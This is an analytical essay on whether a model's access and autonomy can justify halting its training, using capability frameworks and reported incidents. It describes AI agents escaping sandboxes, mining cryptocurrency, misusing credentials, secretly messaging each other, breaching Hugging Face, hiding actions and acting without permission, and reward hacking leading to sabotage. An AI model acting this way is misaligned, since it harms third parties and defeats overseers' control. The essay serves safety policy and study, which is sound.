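# Whether a Model's Access and Autonomy Can Justify Halting Its Training

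## Training halts, deployment gates and the access a model is given

A training halt stops some or all training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model until a stated condition is met. A deployment gate is a rule that bars a developer from releasing a trained model, or expanding its use, until a stated condition is met. Both are discussed mostly in relation to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The condition usually concerns the model's capabilities, meaning what it can do.

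Some proposals for a halt also consider a model's propensity, meaning its tendency to do one thing rather than another when it can do both, and its access to the outside world. Such a rule might stop training once a model can break into well-defended networks, has a record of ignoring limits, and has a working internet connection. Whether the internet connection is relevant depends on what happens to a model before its release. Most people think of it as something a model gets after training, when a company puts it into a product, so it is not obvious why it should affect whether training continues.

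### A model's life before release

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects a huge, fixed body of text and other data and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment. The software compares each prediction with the real text, then discards the prediction. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more probable. This is offline training, and the model has almost no contact with the outside world while it is under way.

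The next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), is training by trial and error. The developer gives the model tools and a task, such as repairing a faulty program. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it on a real computer and returns the output, and the model writes another, perhaps hundreds of times. At the end, a grader (a set of automatic checks or another model) scores the attempt, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever earned a high score. RL of this kind is online training, because the data come from the model's own actions. Any damage a command does is therefore done before the grader scores the attempt.

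Developers normally confine these exercises to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to limit what the model's actions can affect, and they choose how much access it allows. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported in October that OpenAI had switched off real-time internet access for its most advanced systems in training, which now use a stored copy of the web. Unfinished models had therefore had live internet access before release. OpenAI noted that month in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that a model in development may not yet have completed its safety and alignment training, the part meant to make it behave as its developers intend.

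During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, partly to recover from crashes and partly to have something to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three companies' policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. The tests aim to draw out everything the model can do. For a model that works with tools, that tends to mean giving it the tools, so a model being tested can have as much access as a deployed one.

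Before releasing a model to the public, a company may deploy it internally, which means using it for real work such as writing the company's code, running its experiments and reading its documents. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI ran an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, before deploying it internally, and the result could have blocked that deployment. The last step is release. The company can offer access through its servers, where it can still monitor and withdraw the model, or it can publish the weights, which is irreversible.

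The usual terms fit this sequence badly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards to a system, and deployment as releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. On those definitions, internal use is deployment, and an RL run is development even if the model has a live browser. The distinction depends on the developer's purpose at the time, which is a poor guide to what the model can access. A deployed model that summarises memos on a disconnected machine may have access to much less than one still in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research in sandboxes, internal deployment and external deployment, which at least separates employees' use from the public's.

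### What a halt stops and what a gate stops

A training halt may cover a single run, every run above some size, or only RL, like the two-week pause that was part of the slowdown Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. A halt stops further changes to the weights but leaves existing copies as usable as before. A gate blocks deployment but lets training continue.

OpenAI applied a deployment gate on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October as planned. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also did badly on what the company calls scope authorization.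 It would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used external tools and services even where that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks from end to end without human help, which presumably made both faults more worrying, since fewer people would be checking its work.

OpenAI kept training models. It planned to work on the safety of future models, which according to Zeff it expected to be even more capable. Cancelling a launch does not delete the model's weights, or by itself limit what employees do with them. Jain seems to have had this in mind when she said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

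Companies already set conditions on both training and deployment, sometimes in one document. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, commits the company to a deployment gate, under which it will not deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the level above, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026 the company went further and argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. If a regulator adopted that literally, training would halt by default and resume only once someone had made the case for it.

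### Access and autonomy

An access factor, or affordance, is a resource or opportunity to affect the world that a system has in its present setting. The standard example is an internet connection, which lets a model read information and, unless restricted, send it. A code interpreter lets the model run the programs it writes. Credentials (passwords and digital keys) let it act as the employee they belong to. With money, it can rent servers or pay people. Contact with other AI agents lets it split up a job, or ask a system with wider permissions to do what it can't.

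A model often has more access than its task requires. When OpenAI replayed some internal sessions to test a new monitoring system, one agent noticed that a computing resource was missing and began logging in to other running machines under its user's name. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI rated the episode as low in severity, and it had no further consequences. But the agent had used a credential issued for one purpose to get into several machines that its work apparently did not require.

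The autonomy factor is how long a system may act and how little human approval it needs. Suppose two agents have the same tools, but one asks before every command while the other is given a goal on Friday evening and reports back on Monday. The second agent has about sixty hours in which a mistake can grow, or in which it can find a way around an obstacle, before anyone looks. Long sessions may also change how a model behaves. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had found that its model remembered instructions less reliably over long runs, and had changed the model's training in response. The company also let users inspect a session that the monitor had paused and decide whether the model should continue, which restores some human approval.

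A model's access and autonomy depend on the setting it runs in, and an engineer can change either in an afternoon without altering the weights. But its capability and propensity depend largely on the weights, so a copy on another company's servers would mostly retain them.

### Why a rule would combine the measures

A composite trigger is a halt condition that combines several measures, here capability, propensity and access, with autonomy counted alongside access. The case for combining them is that a model causes harm of this sort only if it is able to, tries to, and is in a position where trying has an effect. As a rough formula:

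chance of harm per session = chance that it tries × chance that it is able × chance that the setting lets it through

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts an attack in one of every 1,000 sessions, has the skill to carry out 90% of its attempts, and works in a setting that lets half of those attacks get out. Over 100,000 sessions, the expected number of successful attacks is 45. If the setting were restricted so that only 1% got out, the expected number would fall to 0.9 with no change to the model. Because the expected number also grows with the number of sessions, even a rare bad behavior can matter in RL, where a model may go through an enormous number of them.

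A trigger based on only one measure would misfire. If it used propensity alone, it would halt work on a small model that lies in tests but couldn't hurt anyone. If it used capability alone, it would halt work on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI places at the Critical level for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. That rating describes what the model could do if somebody gave it those tools and that access, and leaves open whether anybody has. The next section therefore distinguishes between absolute, contextual and reachable capability.

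OpenAI similarly separates propensity from access in its own safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists alignment, which makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely; security measures, which limit what a system can access or affect; and monitoring, which detects trouble and allows a response. If propensity and access need separate safeguards, it seems reasonable for a rule to measure them separately too.

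The formula is too simple in one respect, because its terms affect each other. A model that is very good at breaking into computers may be able to get out of a setting its developer thought was closed. A model with GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of reaching for outside tools has a propensity to expand its own access. A low reading on access is therefore less reassuring the higher the other two readings are.

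How a rule combines the three measures also matters. If all three must pass a threshold to trigger a halt, a developer can avoid one by removing the model's access. This may be what the rule was meant to encourage, or it may be a loophole, depending on whether the developer later restores access. If the rule adds up points instead, a sufficiently capable and badly behaved model could trigger a halt even with no access, and the access measure would decide only borderline cases.

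### Two questions that are easy to run together

If a model got all its access at release, an "and" rule could never stop its training, because the access condition would not be met during training. Under a points rule, the access score would stay at zero throughout. An access condition would therefore serve no purpose in a training rule and would belong in a deployment gate.

OpenAI's account from August 2026 suggests that access can begin earlier, during training. The company had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal deployments because it considered these its highest-risk workloads, which can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems, and internal or external networks. This is one developer's description of its own practice, and others may work differently. Still, it is an awkward thing for a developer to volunteer, and OpenAI says that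 tightening its research environments brought great cost and delay. Where its description holds, an access condition measures access that the model actually has during training, and in RL that access is part of the training process itself.

The possibility that an access factor is present before release doesn't justify a halt. Whether one is present is a question of fact, and the answer varies by stage. For pretraining on fixed data, the answer is essentially no. For RL, testing and internal use, it depends on the developer's setup. People disagree about whether "access" is the right word for stored weights, which nobody is running but somebody could steal.

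Access differs from the other two measures because there is an obvious and less disruptive alternative to halting training, which is to remove the access. OpenAI does this by having models practise browsing on a stored copy of the web instead of live sites. A halt can also leave risky access in place. If a company stops an RL run on Monday, a checkpoint from Sunday may still be working in its codebase with the same credentials. But if a model is so good at escaping that its developer no longer trusts the sandbox, disconnecting it may achieve little, and further training could make it better at getting out.

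## How access turns a model's abilities into actions it can take

Whether disconnecting a model makes it safe depends on how much less it can do in its current setting than it could do in others. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, provides terms for describing this difference. Apollo, a London group that evaluates AI models, published the paper in November 2023. Its analysis starts with an AI system's effects on the world and traces their causes backward. Access comes early in that sequence, immediately after the system's behavior.

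### Three kinds of capability

The framework's three kinds of capability differ only in which affordances they count. Absolute capability is everything a system could do with any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could obtain them. Contextual capability is what it can do now with the affordances it has. Reachable capability is contextual capability plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from its present position.

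For a model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. The paper's example of a reachable capability is adding two six-digit numbers. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, might have failed to do this unaided, but with a web browser it could have found an online calculator. The addition was therefore within its reach even before it found one.

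Sharkey and colleagues draw the three as nested sets. In symbols, let s be the system, A the affordances it has now, and B(s, A) the set of behaviors that s could produce with A. Let A* be A plus everything s could eventually obtain by starting from A, and let U be all the affordances anyone could hypothetically give it. Then:

contextual capability = B(s, A)

reachable capability = B(s, A*)

absolute capability = B(s, U)

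B(s, A) ⊆ B(s, A*) ⊆ B(s, U)

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The nesting follows because A is part of A* and A* is part of U, so long as an extra affordance never removes a behavior. A* can grow in steps. The system might use a browser to get an email account, the account to rent a server, and the server to run more copies of itself.

In practice, an evaluator has to restrict U to ordinary tools, such as a terminal, a browser and some money. Otherwise the affordances in U would include access to a much stronger model, through which a weak model could do almost anything, and the absolute set would no longer distinguish one system from another.

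None of these sets describes a system's propensity. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, could produce harmful text but had a propensity not to. It usually refused requests for such text, though users who found the right wording could get it to comply. Sharkey and colleagues expect propensity to be harder to test than capability. One demonstration proves that a system can do something dangerous, but to show that it isn't inclined to, an evaluator needs a representative sample of the many settings it might meet.

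### One model in four settings

The table below describes a hypothetical model that, with suitable tools, can hold a conversation, write and run programs, find unknown flaws in network software, and rent and operate servers. It learned all of this in pretraining, and the pretraining row describes the last few batches, so its absolute capabilities are practically the same in every row.

| Setting | Affordances | Contextual capabilities | Reachable capabilities |
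|---|---|---|---|
| Cold storage, on a disconnected drive | None | None | None |
| Offline pretraining | The current batch of fixed text | Predicting the next fragment | About the same |
| Sandbox with one permitted network service, a server that supplies approved software packages | A terminal, the sandbox's files, the package server | Writing and running programs, installing packages, probing the server for flaws | If the server has a flaw the model can exploit, whatever is possible from that server, perhaps including the open internet; if not, a little more than now, thanks to the packages |
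| Agent on the live internet | A terminal, a browser, an email account, a payment card | Talking to strangers, running programs, attacking exposed machines, renting servers | Also whatever is possible with the machines, accounts and people it wins over |

The cold storage row follows an example in the paper. A saved model can't chat, or do anything to make itself able to chat, until somebody loads it. A thief could also load it, and a later section discusses whether the possibility of theft counts as access.

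During offline pretraining, the absolute set may grow a great deal while the other two hardly change. For example, a model that learns to find software flaws during the run still only predicts text.

In the sandbox, the reachable set depends on whether the package server has a flaw, and perhaps nobody knows whether it does. The developer's list of permitted connections is the same either way, so an access score based on the list would describe A but not A*. The score would also be the same for a weaker model that could not exploit the flaw even if it found it.

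Even the agent on the live internet can't take every action in the absolute set. For example, it can't operate a laboratory robot that isn't online, although it might be able to pay a laboratory worker to operate it.

### The objection that access belongs to release

If developers granted access only at release, every training run would get an access score of zero, so the score couldn't help separate dangerous runs from safe ones. The category objection is that the rule judges a model's training by a feature of its use.

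*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shares the underlying intuition. It separates "intrinsic" factors, which are a model's capabilities and propensities, from "extrinsic" ones, which are its deployment context, affordances and permissions. Its advice on the extrinsic factors is largely about deployment: which uses to forgo, which tools a task needs, and what the system may do with them. It focuses on these factors because researchers don't agree on which capabilities would let a system escape human control, or at what level. Charlotte Stix is an author of both papers, so they don't represent rival schools. The playbook also counts AI research and development as a high-stakes deployment environment, although a developer can use a model for that work long before the public gets it.

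The objection holds if its premise is true, but Sharkey and colleagues deny the premise. They argue that the distinction between training and deployment "is only relevant for risk because it reflects, albeit imperfectly, the affordances available" to the system. Release is therefore a proxy for access, and a regulator who can examine access directly doesn't need the proxy.

They name four things that determine access: how widely the system is distributed, which tools and interfaces it has, whether its training is online or offline, and what guardrails limit it. Only distribution is closely tied to release. The developer also decides the other three for a training run. Online training matters most here because it requires giving the model some affordances. If the training environment is the real world, the run has much in common with a deployment.

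The paper therefore recommends against training experiments that give a system unconstrained internet access or full administrative control of a computing cluster. It recommends that developers register experiments in advance and get approval for them when the system is highly capable or has large affordances. A publicly accountable institution would make the final decision. Withholding approval would have much the same effect as halting training. The paper also lists pausing training among the actions that a worrying evaluation should trigger.

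This answers the objection in principle, because access can vary between training runs and so can help to sort them. But the paper doesn't count how many runs have had dangerous access, and the objection is still close to right for offline pretraining.

### Whether access and capability are independent

Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capability and available affordances as "orthogonal" and hold that a system needs more auditing as either one rises. The four settings fit this description, since moving the model from a drive to the internet changes A but not B(s, U), while pretraining raises B(s, U) but not A. However, the paper also discusses two complications that both seem to count against the claim that capability and affordances are orthogonal.

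A very capable system may turn slight access into much more. In the paper's example, a dangerous system's only contact with the outside world is a single terminal, through which it talks to researchers. If it is persuasive enough, it may get them to connect it to the internet. Such a system has small contextual capabilities, meaning what it can do with its current access, but dangerously large reachable capabilities, which include what it could do with the access it can gain.

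Stix and colleagues extend this worry to permissions, which they distinguish from affordances. A system may have the technical means to post on a social media site but lack permission, or the reverse, and an advanced system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant whichever is missing. Permissions also have to be enforced by something other than the model's own compliance. Posting is outside the contextual set if the software blocks it, but inside the set if the only barrier is an instruction not to post, in which case the outcome depends on propensity. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to continue without asking, which was part of why it wasn't released, was a weakness of this kind.

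The terminal example shows that A* depends on s. If two systems start with the same A, the more capable one will tend to have the larger A*. This doesn't contradict the original claim, which was about A, but it does mean that no one can measure reachable capability by inspecting the setting alone.

The other complication is that expensive, capable systems attract thieves and are more likely than weak ones to be able to escape by copying themselves elsewhere. One paper concludes that capability and access may therefore become positively correlated at high levels of capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* suggests a more mundane cause, which is that people will give better systems more tools because those systems can do more with them. This seems likely to matter sooner than self-copying because it doesn't require a security failure.

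Capability and access are distinct and can be measured separately even when they are correlated, but the correlation affects how many models have both. Suppose one model in ten is capable enough to worry about and one in ten has wide access. If the two were unrelated, one model in a hundred would have both. If the capable models were the same ones that had wide access, one in ten would have both, and a regulator who assumed independence would underestimate the number of worrying cases tenfold.

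The framework's own account of training implies that access also contributes to capability over a whole run. As the paper maintains, adding an affordance doesn't immediately change a model's absolute capability. But in online training, the model learns from what its affordances let it do. A model that practises on live websites should get better at using them, and the improvement goes into its weights.

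The word "affordance" adds some confusion. The psychologist James Gibson introduced it for the opportunities that an environment offers to a particular agent. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. If access meant affordances in Gibson's sense, it could not be independent of capability, by definition. A security flaw in a server, for example, would count as access only for a model that could exploit it. Sharkey and colleagues avoid this problem only if "environmental resources and opportunities" means things one could list without knowing which model is present, such as connections, credentials, tools, and funds.

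So the access a developer has granted is independent of the system's absolute capability at a given moment, but not of its reachable capability, which is what a regulator would most like to know. Reachable capability is hard to estimate because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, behavioral tests can show that a system has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. If a developer reports no way out of its sandbox, that means only that its own tests found none. More thorough testing is also risky, since a realistic test of whether a model can get out gives it a chance to do so. Sharkey and colleagues compare such tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it, and want a risk assessment first.

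### What the word "dangerous" describes

Philosophers who study ability drew a similar distinction well before it was applied to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a racquet and a ball. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one. Contextual capability is close to specific ability, and absolute capability is close to general ability. Reachable capability doesn't clearly match either one. It would cover a player who has no racquet but could buy one at a nearby shop.

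Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the distinction to AI models. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model tries to do a task, in their thin sense, if the best explanation of its output is that it was aiming at the task. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, an evaluator can change 23 to 24 and see whether the answer changes, then reword the question and see whether the answer stays the same. A model that passes both tests was probably adding. Failure in one setting is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it may succeed under other conditions.

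They then consider a content filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model and filter together lack the ability to produce that output, but the model alone still has the general ability, which the filter masks. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which nobody can break while it is wrapped. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* points out that such a vase is still fragile.

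A sandbox removes a model's specific abilities but leaves its general ones in the weights, available in any other setting. Bubble wrap similarly keeps a vase from breaking without making it less fragile. The most important difference is that a model, unlike a vase, might be able to remove its own restraints.

Harding and Sharadin also give some support for measuring propensity separately. They argue that the usual training on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries to produce, say, hate speech, and for most capabilities has little effect on whether it succeeds when it tries. But they define the model more narrowly than Sharkey and colleagues define the system. For Harding and Sharadin, the model is only the function that its weights and architecture compute, so prompts and surrounding software are background conditions. Sharkey and colleagues count standing prompts and attached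 databases as part of the system. If a developer added a manual for hacking software to the standing prompt, the system's absolute capability might increase on Sharkey and colleagues' account, while only the conditions would change on Harding and Sharadin's. Harding and Sharadin regard the choice between these definitions as largely one of convention. That is reasonable in philosophy, but it would let a developer move an item from one score to the other.

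In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a model is dangerous depends on its setting. They observe that the text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the page it links to, which the model writing the email never sees. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety can't be answered without specifying a context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that safety engineers already assess self-driving cars this way, for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models, by contrast, typically looks at questions that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control.

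*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. That seems right, and it is compatible with their essay, which is mainly about misuse and which they think applies less strongly to accidents. The phishing example works because a person is hiding a bad purpose from the model. When a model breaks out of a sandbox during training, there may be no such person, and the model may have all the context it needs to tell that it is going somewhere it shouldn't.

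Two exact copies of a set of weights can differ in access, with one stored in a vault and the other running with an engineer's credentials. If only the running copy is dangerous, then danger is what the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick called an extrinsic disposition, one that a perfect duplicate of the object might lack. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* disputes her definition, partly on grounds of simplicity. A regulator doesn't need to settle that dispute but does have to decide what a halt is for. If its purpose is to prevent harm during training, the model's setting matters and access belongs in the rule. If its purpose is to keep weights with certain general abilities from existing, access during training matters much less, because whoever holds the finished weights can connect them to anything. The category objection's conclusion then still holds, but for a different reason. Access does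 vary during training, but it is a poor guide to what people could later do with the weights.

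## What models can reach while they are being trained and tested

Developers of AI agents usually train them offline first and then online, and a model's access changes sharply between the two. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the whole process for ROME, an agent made by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team first trained an existing language model on about 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of programming tasks and general text. They then trained it on about 300 billion tokens of synthetic sessions in which stronger models had operated things like file systems and simulated online shops.

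In both stages, ROME only predicted text. The stronger models did need some access to produce their sessions, so a regulator looking for access in offline training might find it in the preparation of the data. But those were different models, and they did their work earlier, in sandboxes.

During RL, ROME acted on its own to work on tasks in sandboxes, which engineers call a rollout. The ROME team cites earlier work that puts rollouts at roughly 70% of the cost of RL, so most of what a developer pays for is the model's own activity. The team's software could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Because the weights keep changing during training, the model that is acting differs slightly from the version tested a few days earlier.

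### Why developers connect a model that is still learning

The most basic need is to run code. Each of ROME's programming tasks came with a prepared computing environment, commands for building the program, and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. If nothing could run, a grader would have to judge a repair by reading it. Even with tests, the team warned that a weak test can reward flawed work, and that a model may then learn to exploit the grader instead of doing the task.

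Most programs also depend on other people's software, which the model has to download before it can build them. OpenAI therefore gave agents in its research environments a way to install packages, along with a command line, Python and a browser. Some tasks were supposed to run without internet access, while others needed limited browsing or downloads.

Developers have another reason to give models broad access in training: they want training to resemble the product. The ROME team noted that an agent can perform much worse in production if the software around it differs from what it had in training, so the team ran the product's own agent software inside the training system. A developer who follows that logic will tend to give a model in training whatever access it will have at release, and a rule that removes some of that access will reduce performance somewhat.

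Models run unsupervised for long stretches partly because they produce too many commands for people to approve. If 10,000 sandboxes each produced one command a minute, people would have to approve 10,000 commands a minute. Long runs also teach models things that short runs can't. A model learns to recover from a failed plan only if it runs long enough for a plan to fail, which may take many steps on a large programming task.

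Some of this access has substitutes. The ROME team built a web shop from real product catalogs, generated artificial billing systems, and had language models play the customers. OpenAI's stored copy of the web is another substitute. These substitutes are less complete than the real thing, which can cause other problems.

On May 8, 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs received a spreadsheet task with links to online documents, which it couldn't open because OpenAI had blocked internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent worked on it at length and tried without success to reach the outside through one of the few tools it had. Four days later, an agent in another run, which had web access, couldn't get a database file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. Both agents had a reason to go looking because their tasks required something they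 couldn't get.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments where a model can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehavior. In a review that spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the RL environments in its production mix for faults that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

Anthropic then tested the idea by training a model on 80 real RL environments that the company knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated scenarios afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that the content of training can change a model's propensity to misbehave. It is weaker evidence of how much a normal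 run would change it, because a normal run mixes its bad environments with a much larger number of sound ones. Another language model simulated every tool the model used, so none of the attacks touched a real computer.

Disconnecting an environment lowers the access score, but it may also raise the model's propensity to get around limits unless someone removes the tasks that need a connection.

### ROME's unauthorised connection

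The ROME case became widely known in March 2026, some months after the team first described it. The team had expected its sandboxes to keep each task separate. Each sandbox had its own rules for network traffic, and an agent that crashed or damaged its files was not supposed to affect anything outside its sandbox.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn digital money. The team suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had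 started the commands that produced the traffic.

In the most striking instance, the model connected a cloud machine to an outside address in a way that allows remote control. It also diverted some of the team's processors to cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was part of any task or needed to complete one.

This is direct evidence about training, since the servers were training servers and the commands came from the model under training. It doesn't show why the model did it. The team calls the behavior an instrumental side effect of RL, meaning the model picked it up as a means to other ends. That may be right, but it is hard to see how mining would help a program pass its unit tests, and the team reports no comparison with the same model before RL. It is also unclear whether the sandbox's network rules were too loose or the model got past them. In the previous section's terms, the outside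 connection may have been part of the model's contextual capability all along, or only reachable.

The team describes a remedy aimed at the model's propensity to misbehave. The team sorted the incidents in its logs into three groups: harmful actions, disregard for limits, and concealment or other dishonesty. It then built ordinary-looking tasks that contained traps, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file seems the quickest way to finish. For each task, it produced an example answer that avoided the trap, and it used these answers in later training.

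ROME was not a frontier model. It solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard software-repair benchmark, when larger models did considerably better. A composite trigger that required frontier-level capability would not have applied to ROME, even though it was misbehaving and had a connection it could use to do so. That may be acceptable, because a weak model can do only limited harm with a connection. The damage the team reported was wasted computing power, higher costs, and legal and reputational risk.

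### OpenAI's training runs in May and June

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) describes similar behavior in much more capable models. In May and June, OpenAI began RL runs for several research models that it never intended to release. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but agents were leaving messages for one another by mid-May, and at least one had reached the internet by May 26.

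A deployment gate would not have helped with these models, because they were not going to be deployed. If access matters for a model that stays inside the company, a rule has to cover that access during training or internal use.

Some of the questionable activity didn't require getting past a restriction. In the experiment with the missing database file, where web access was available, another agent looked for the file on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using a user's login token that someone had already exposed publicly. The agent was allowed to connect to the site, but presumably not to use someone else's credential.

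After the summer's events, OpenAI reviewed the records with an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on in one run that contributed to the model later responsible for most of the trouble. The agents searched for hidden files or grading code, inspected network settings, and tested the limits of their tools. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased over such a run.

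OpenAI reports that training then reinforced the probing. RL favors everything the model did in a high-scoring attempt, so probing that accompanied a success would become more common whether or not it caused the success. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in later tests. But a rising rate of probing could also mean that a more capable model finds more things to probe, and nobody can separate the two explanations without a matching run in sealed environments. The trend is still bad, because access in training might strengthen the habit of seeking more access as well as improve a model's skills, as noted earlier.

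The unauthorised messages suggest another way a habit can spread. OpenAI deliberately lets agents work together in some training environments, and it believes the models generalised from these to environments where it had withheld communication tools. If so, an inspector who examined one sealed environment would learn little about its risk without knowing what the model had practised elsewhere.

When OpenAI first gave a timeline, Willison (2026), a software developer and commentator, suspected that the events' origin in training, rather than evaluation, was key to understanding what went wrong. The evidence about the training events is also the least checked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review, concentrated on July 7 to July 13 and excluded the earlier training events. What is publicly known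 about May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing its account, which includes the embarrassing admission that an internal team saw both the messages and the disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't grasp their significance.

By contrast, Anthropic found only four serious incidents when it searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments, for signs that a model had reached the internet. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of them, so this one may also have missed some. Still, the results suggest that RL with tools need not lead to break-ins, and that how often they happen depends a good deal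 on the developer's environments.

### The July tests

The break-in that made OpenAI's case famous happened during testing. In July the company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do.

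Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents that should have been isolated from one another used the board to share discoveries and divide up the work. They reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Later they gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and announced its part in the incident two days later. It found no effect on customers' data. Its response included quarantining the main model's weights and pausing some RL training.

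The model behind most of this was one of the research models whose RL training had begun in the spring, which loosely links the two periods. The July events are strong evidence that a model under test can reach more than its developer intended. They are weaker evidence about training, because the model in such tests is asked to hack something, while RL tasks involve spreadsheets, software repairs and much else. A rule that applied only to training runs would not have covered the July tests.

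### A hundredfold difference between settings

OpenAI later built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It compared the research set-up with the system prompt and harness that ChatGPT's users get. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions, and the harness is the software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. Using the production prompt and harness could reduce the measured tendency more than 100-fold.

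The July tests also ran without two protections that OpenAI's products have: classifiers that look for dangerous activity and an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions. OpenAI had not applied the monitoring it used on many frontier RL runs and most internal coding work to the tests either. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

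According to the category objection in the previous section, a model's access begins to matter only at release. OpenAI's measurement suggests that, for some kinds of harm, a model can be more dangerous before release than after, because the laboratory left out protections that the product includes. A regulator who inspected only the product would have seen only the safer setting.

But the hundredfold figure measures a change in propensity, meaning how readily the model attacked. That change came from the prompt and harness, and OpenAI does not attribute the fall to any difference in network access. Sharkey and colleagues count a standing prompt as part of the system, so by their definition the system itself had changed. The result therefore doesn't measure how much of the danger came from the network connection, or how much safer a sealed environment would have been. It also comes from tests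 in which the model was assigned to exploit software, so it doesn't measure how often a model attacks anything during RL, or how often ChatGPT does so in ordinary use.

OpenAI says the rate "could fall" by this much, which describes a possible drop rather than an average over models and tasks. Even if the rate per session falls, the total number of attacks may not, because release increases the number of sessions. If a model attacks in one of every 50 research sessions and one of every 5,000 product sessions of the same kind, then 10,000 research sessions would produce 200 attacks, and so would a million product sessions. Release also gives access to people who want the model to attack something. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's prompt or harness.

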